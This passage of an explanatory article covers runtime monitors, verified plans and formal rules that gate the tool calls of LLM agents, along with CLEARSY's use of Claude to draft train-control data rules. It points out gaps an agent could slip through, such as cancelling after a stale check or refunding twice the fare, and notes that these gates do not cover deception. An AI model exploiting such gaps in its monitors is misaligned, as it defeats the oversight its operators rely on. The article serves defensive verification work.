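| Files, documents and terminal commands | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

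With Soteria, no model violated a formula in any task. In airline and retail tasks the agent also succeeded much more often, probably because the plan specified its next step. In the third group it completed eight tasks, compared with 13 without a gate, although only five of those 13 were free of violations.

The monitor accounts for the lack of violations. In airline tests with two weaker models, verified plans alone still led to 12 and 22 violations, and adding the monitor reduced both to zero. The proof is useful for rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, because a monitor can block a forbidden call but cannot make the agent perform a required one.

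Zero violations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only breaches of the formulas that the monitor enforces count as violations. He and colleagues had to correct some formulas and add missing ones while auditing their results. The formulas quoted above also have gaps. The first accepts any earlier check, however old, so an agent could check a booking, wait until the flight has left and then cancel. (KI-LOK's train similarly relied on a permission that was no longer valid.) The refund rule requires the amount to depend on the look-up but does not specify how, so a refund of twice the fare could satisfy it.

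The proof about the plan also assumes that each tool behaves as described. The monitor can stop the agent when a result contradicts the description, but by then the tool has already acted. The gate does not check what the agent tells the customer. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves properties of a similar gate, excludes deception and manipulation for this reason. Its guarantee also holds only if every external effect passes through the gate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that such checks depend as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If the record does not show whether an account number came from the customer or from a stranger's email, no rule can distinguish the two cases.

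Some of this work closely resembles an interlocking proof. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides the inductive step by showing that if the record obeys the rules before a call, it still obeys them after any call the gate lets through. *Tether* (2026) examines whether the rules together achieve their purpose. Its example policy has 24 rules, and a proof by induction shows that they keep secret data from reaching the agent, however many actions it takes. A language model wrote the proof, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it.

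### When a language model writes the rules

To use such gates widely, companies will want AI to write the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that uses a language model to turn each clause of a policy into a candidate rule and checks the candidates before using them. The checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidates for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

One clause told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools needed to authenticate them. The rule was safe but useless, like an interlocking that holds every signal at red. NOMOS catches such errors by comparing each rule with the list of tools, without using a prover.

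A rule with the wrong meaning is harder to catch. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests that agents had made in successful runs. This method can find rules that block too much, but it would miss a rule that allowed too much, because that rule would block nothing in the replay.

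Yu and colleagues also measured violations against a separate encoding of the policy, not the rules that their gate enforced. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. Checking the calls only against the gate's own rules would have missed the remaining violations.

### Cheaper proofs

AI has meanwhile made proofs much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of its agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. As in Paris, a small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

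For railways, this could remove much of the work of finding helper properties, which Alstom's engineers had to write by hand. AI agents could make thousands of attempts and let the prover reject the wrong ones.

AI would still save only some of the work. If it had done all the modelling and proof for New York's Flushing line, about two thirds of the work would have remained, mostly discussions with the designers.

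Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusually easy to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. A mathematician can read the formal version, confirm that it matches what Fermat meant, and leave the rest to the checker. A safety specification may have hundreds of formulas, and the proof also depends on assumptions about equipment and people. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and part of ARIA's programme is meant to help people review them. Dickson had likewise expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling and specification.

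AI can draft specifications too, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a draft means what its readers think it means. If an AI writes both the program and its specification, both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will then succeed despite it.

### Rules for train-control data

Railway engineers are already trying out this division of labour. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a CLEARSY project in which the language model Claude helps check data for the European Train Control System. Much of this data concerns balises, transponders between the rails that send information to passing trains. Claude drafts rules in the mathematical language of B, a solver checks the data against them, and an engineer reviews every rule.

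The project lists 147 rules from the European specifications. Only 43 can be checked from a description of the track, because the others concern things such as how onboard computers behave or how messages are encoded. By July 2026, the team had formalised 22 of the 43, plus 60 rules from engineering practice.

One rule sets a minimum distance of five metres between balises in the same group. The solver counts in centimetres, so the formal version is:

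for any two balises *b* and *b′* of the same group on the same track segment, with *b* before *b′*: position(*b′*) − position(*b*) ≥ 500

Some early drafts of distance rules used unscaled numbers. With 5 in place of 500, this rule would require a gap of only five centimetres, and the solver would correctly report that balises a metre apart satisfied it.

The corrected rule still has a gap, because it compares only balises on the same segment. If a segment boundary falls between two balises that are two metres apart, the rule never compares them. Lecomte and Germain list the check across segments as work still to do. A reader could not find the gap from the solver's output without comparing the formula with the original requirement.

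Other mistakes are easier to catch automatically. Claude once wrote a simulator scenario in the correct format, but it failed to load. The solver also reports separately when a rule has nothing to check, so nobody mistakes an empty result for a success. In a test with planted errors, 28 of 42 rules found no violation, seven found planted violations, and seven had no relevant data. The test shows that the solver applies these rules properly, but it cannot show that the rules match the European specifications.

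CLEARSY gives that task to people. It already required an engineer other than the designer to review each rule, and it now does the same for Claude's rules. The reviewer compares the formula with the original clause and rejects it if it covers more or less than the clause or uses the wrong units. Lecomte and Germain warn that "a wrong rule lets errors through". They have not yet published how many of Claude's rules the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took, so it is too early to say how much work Claude saves.
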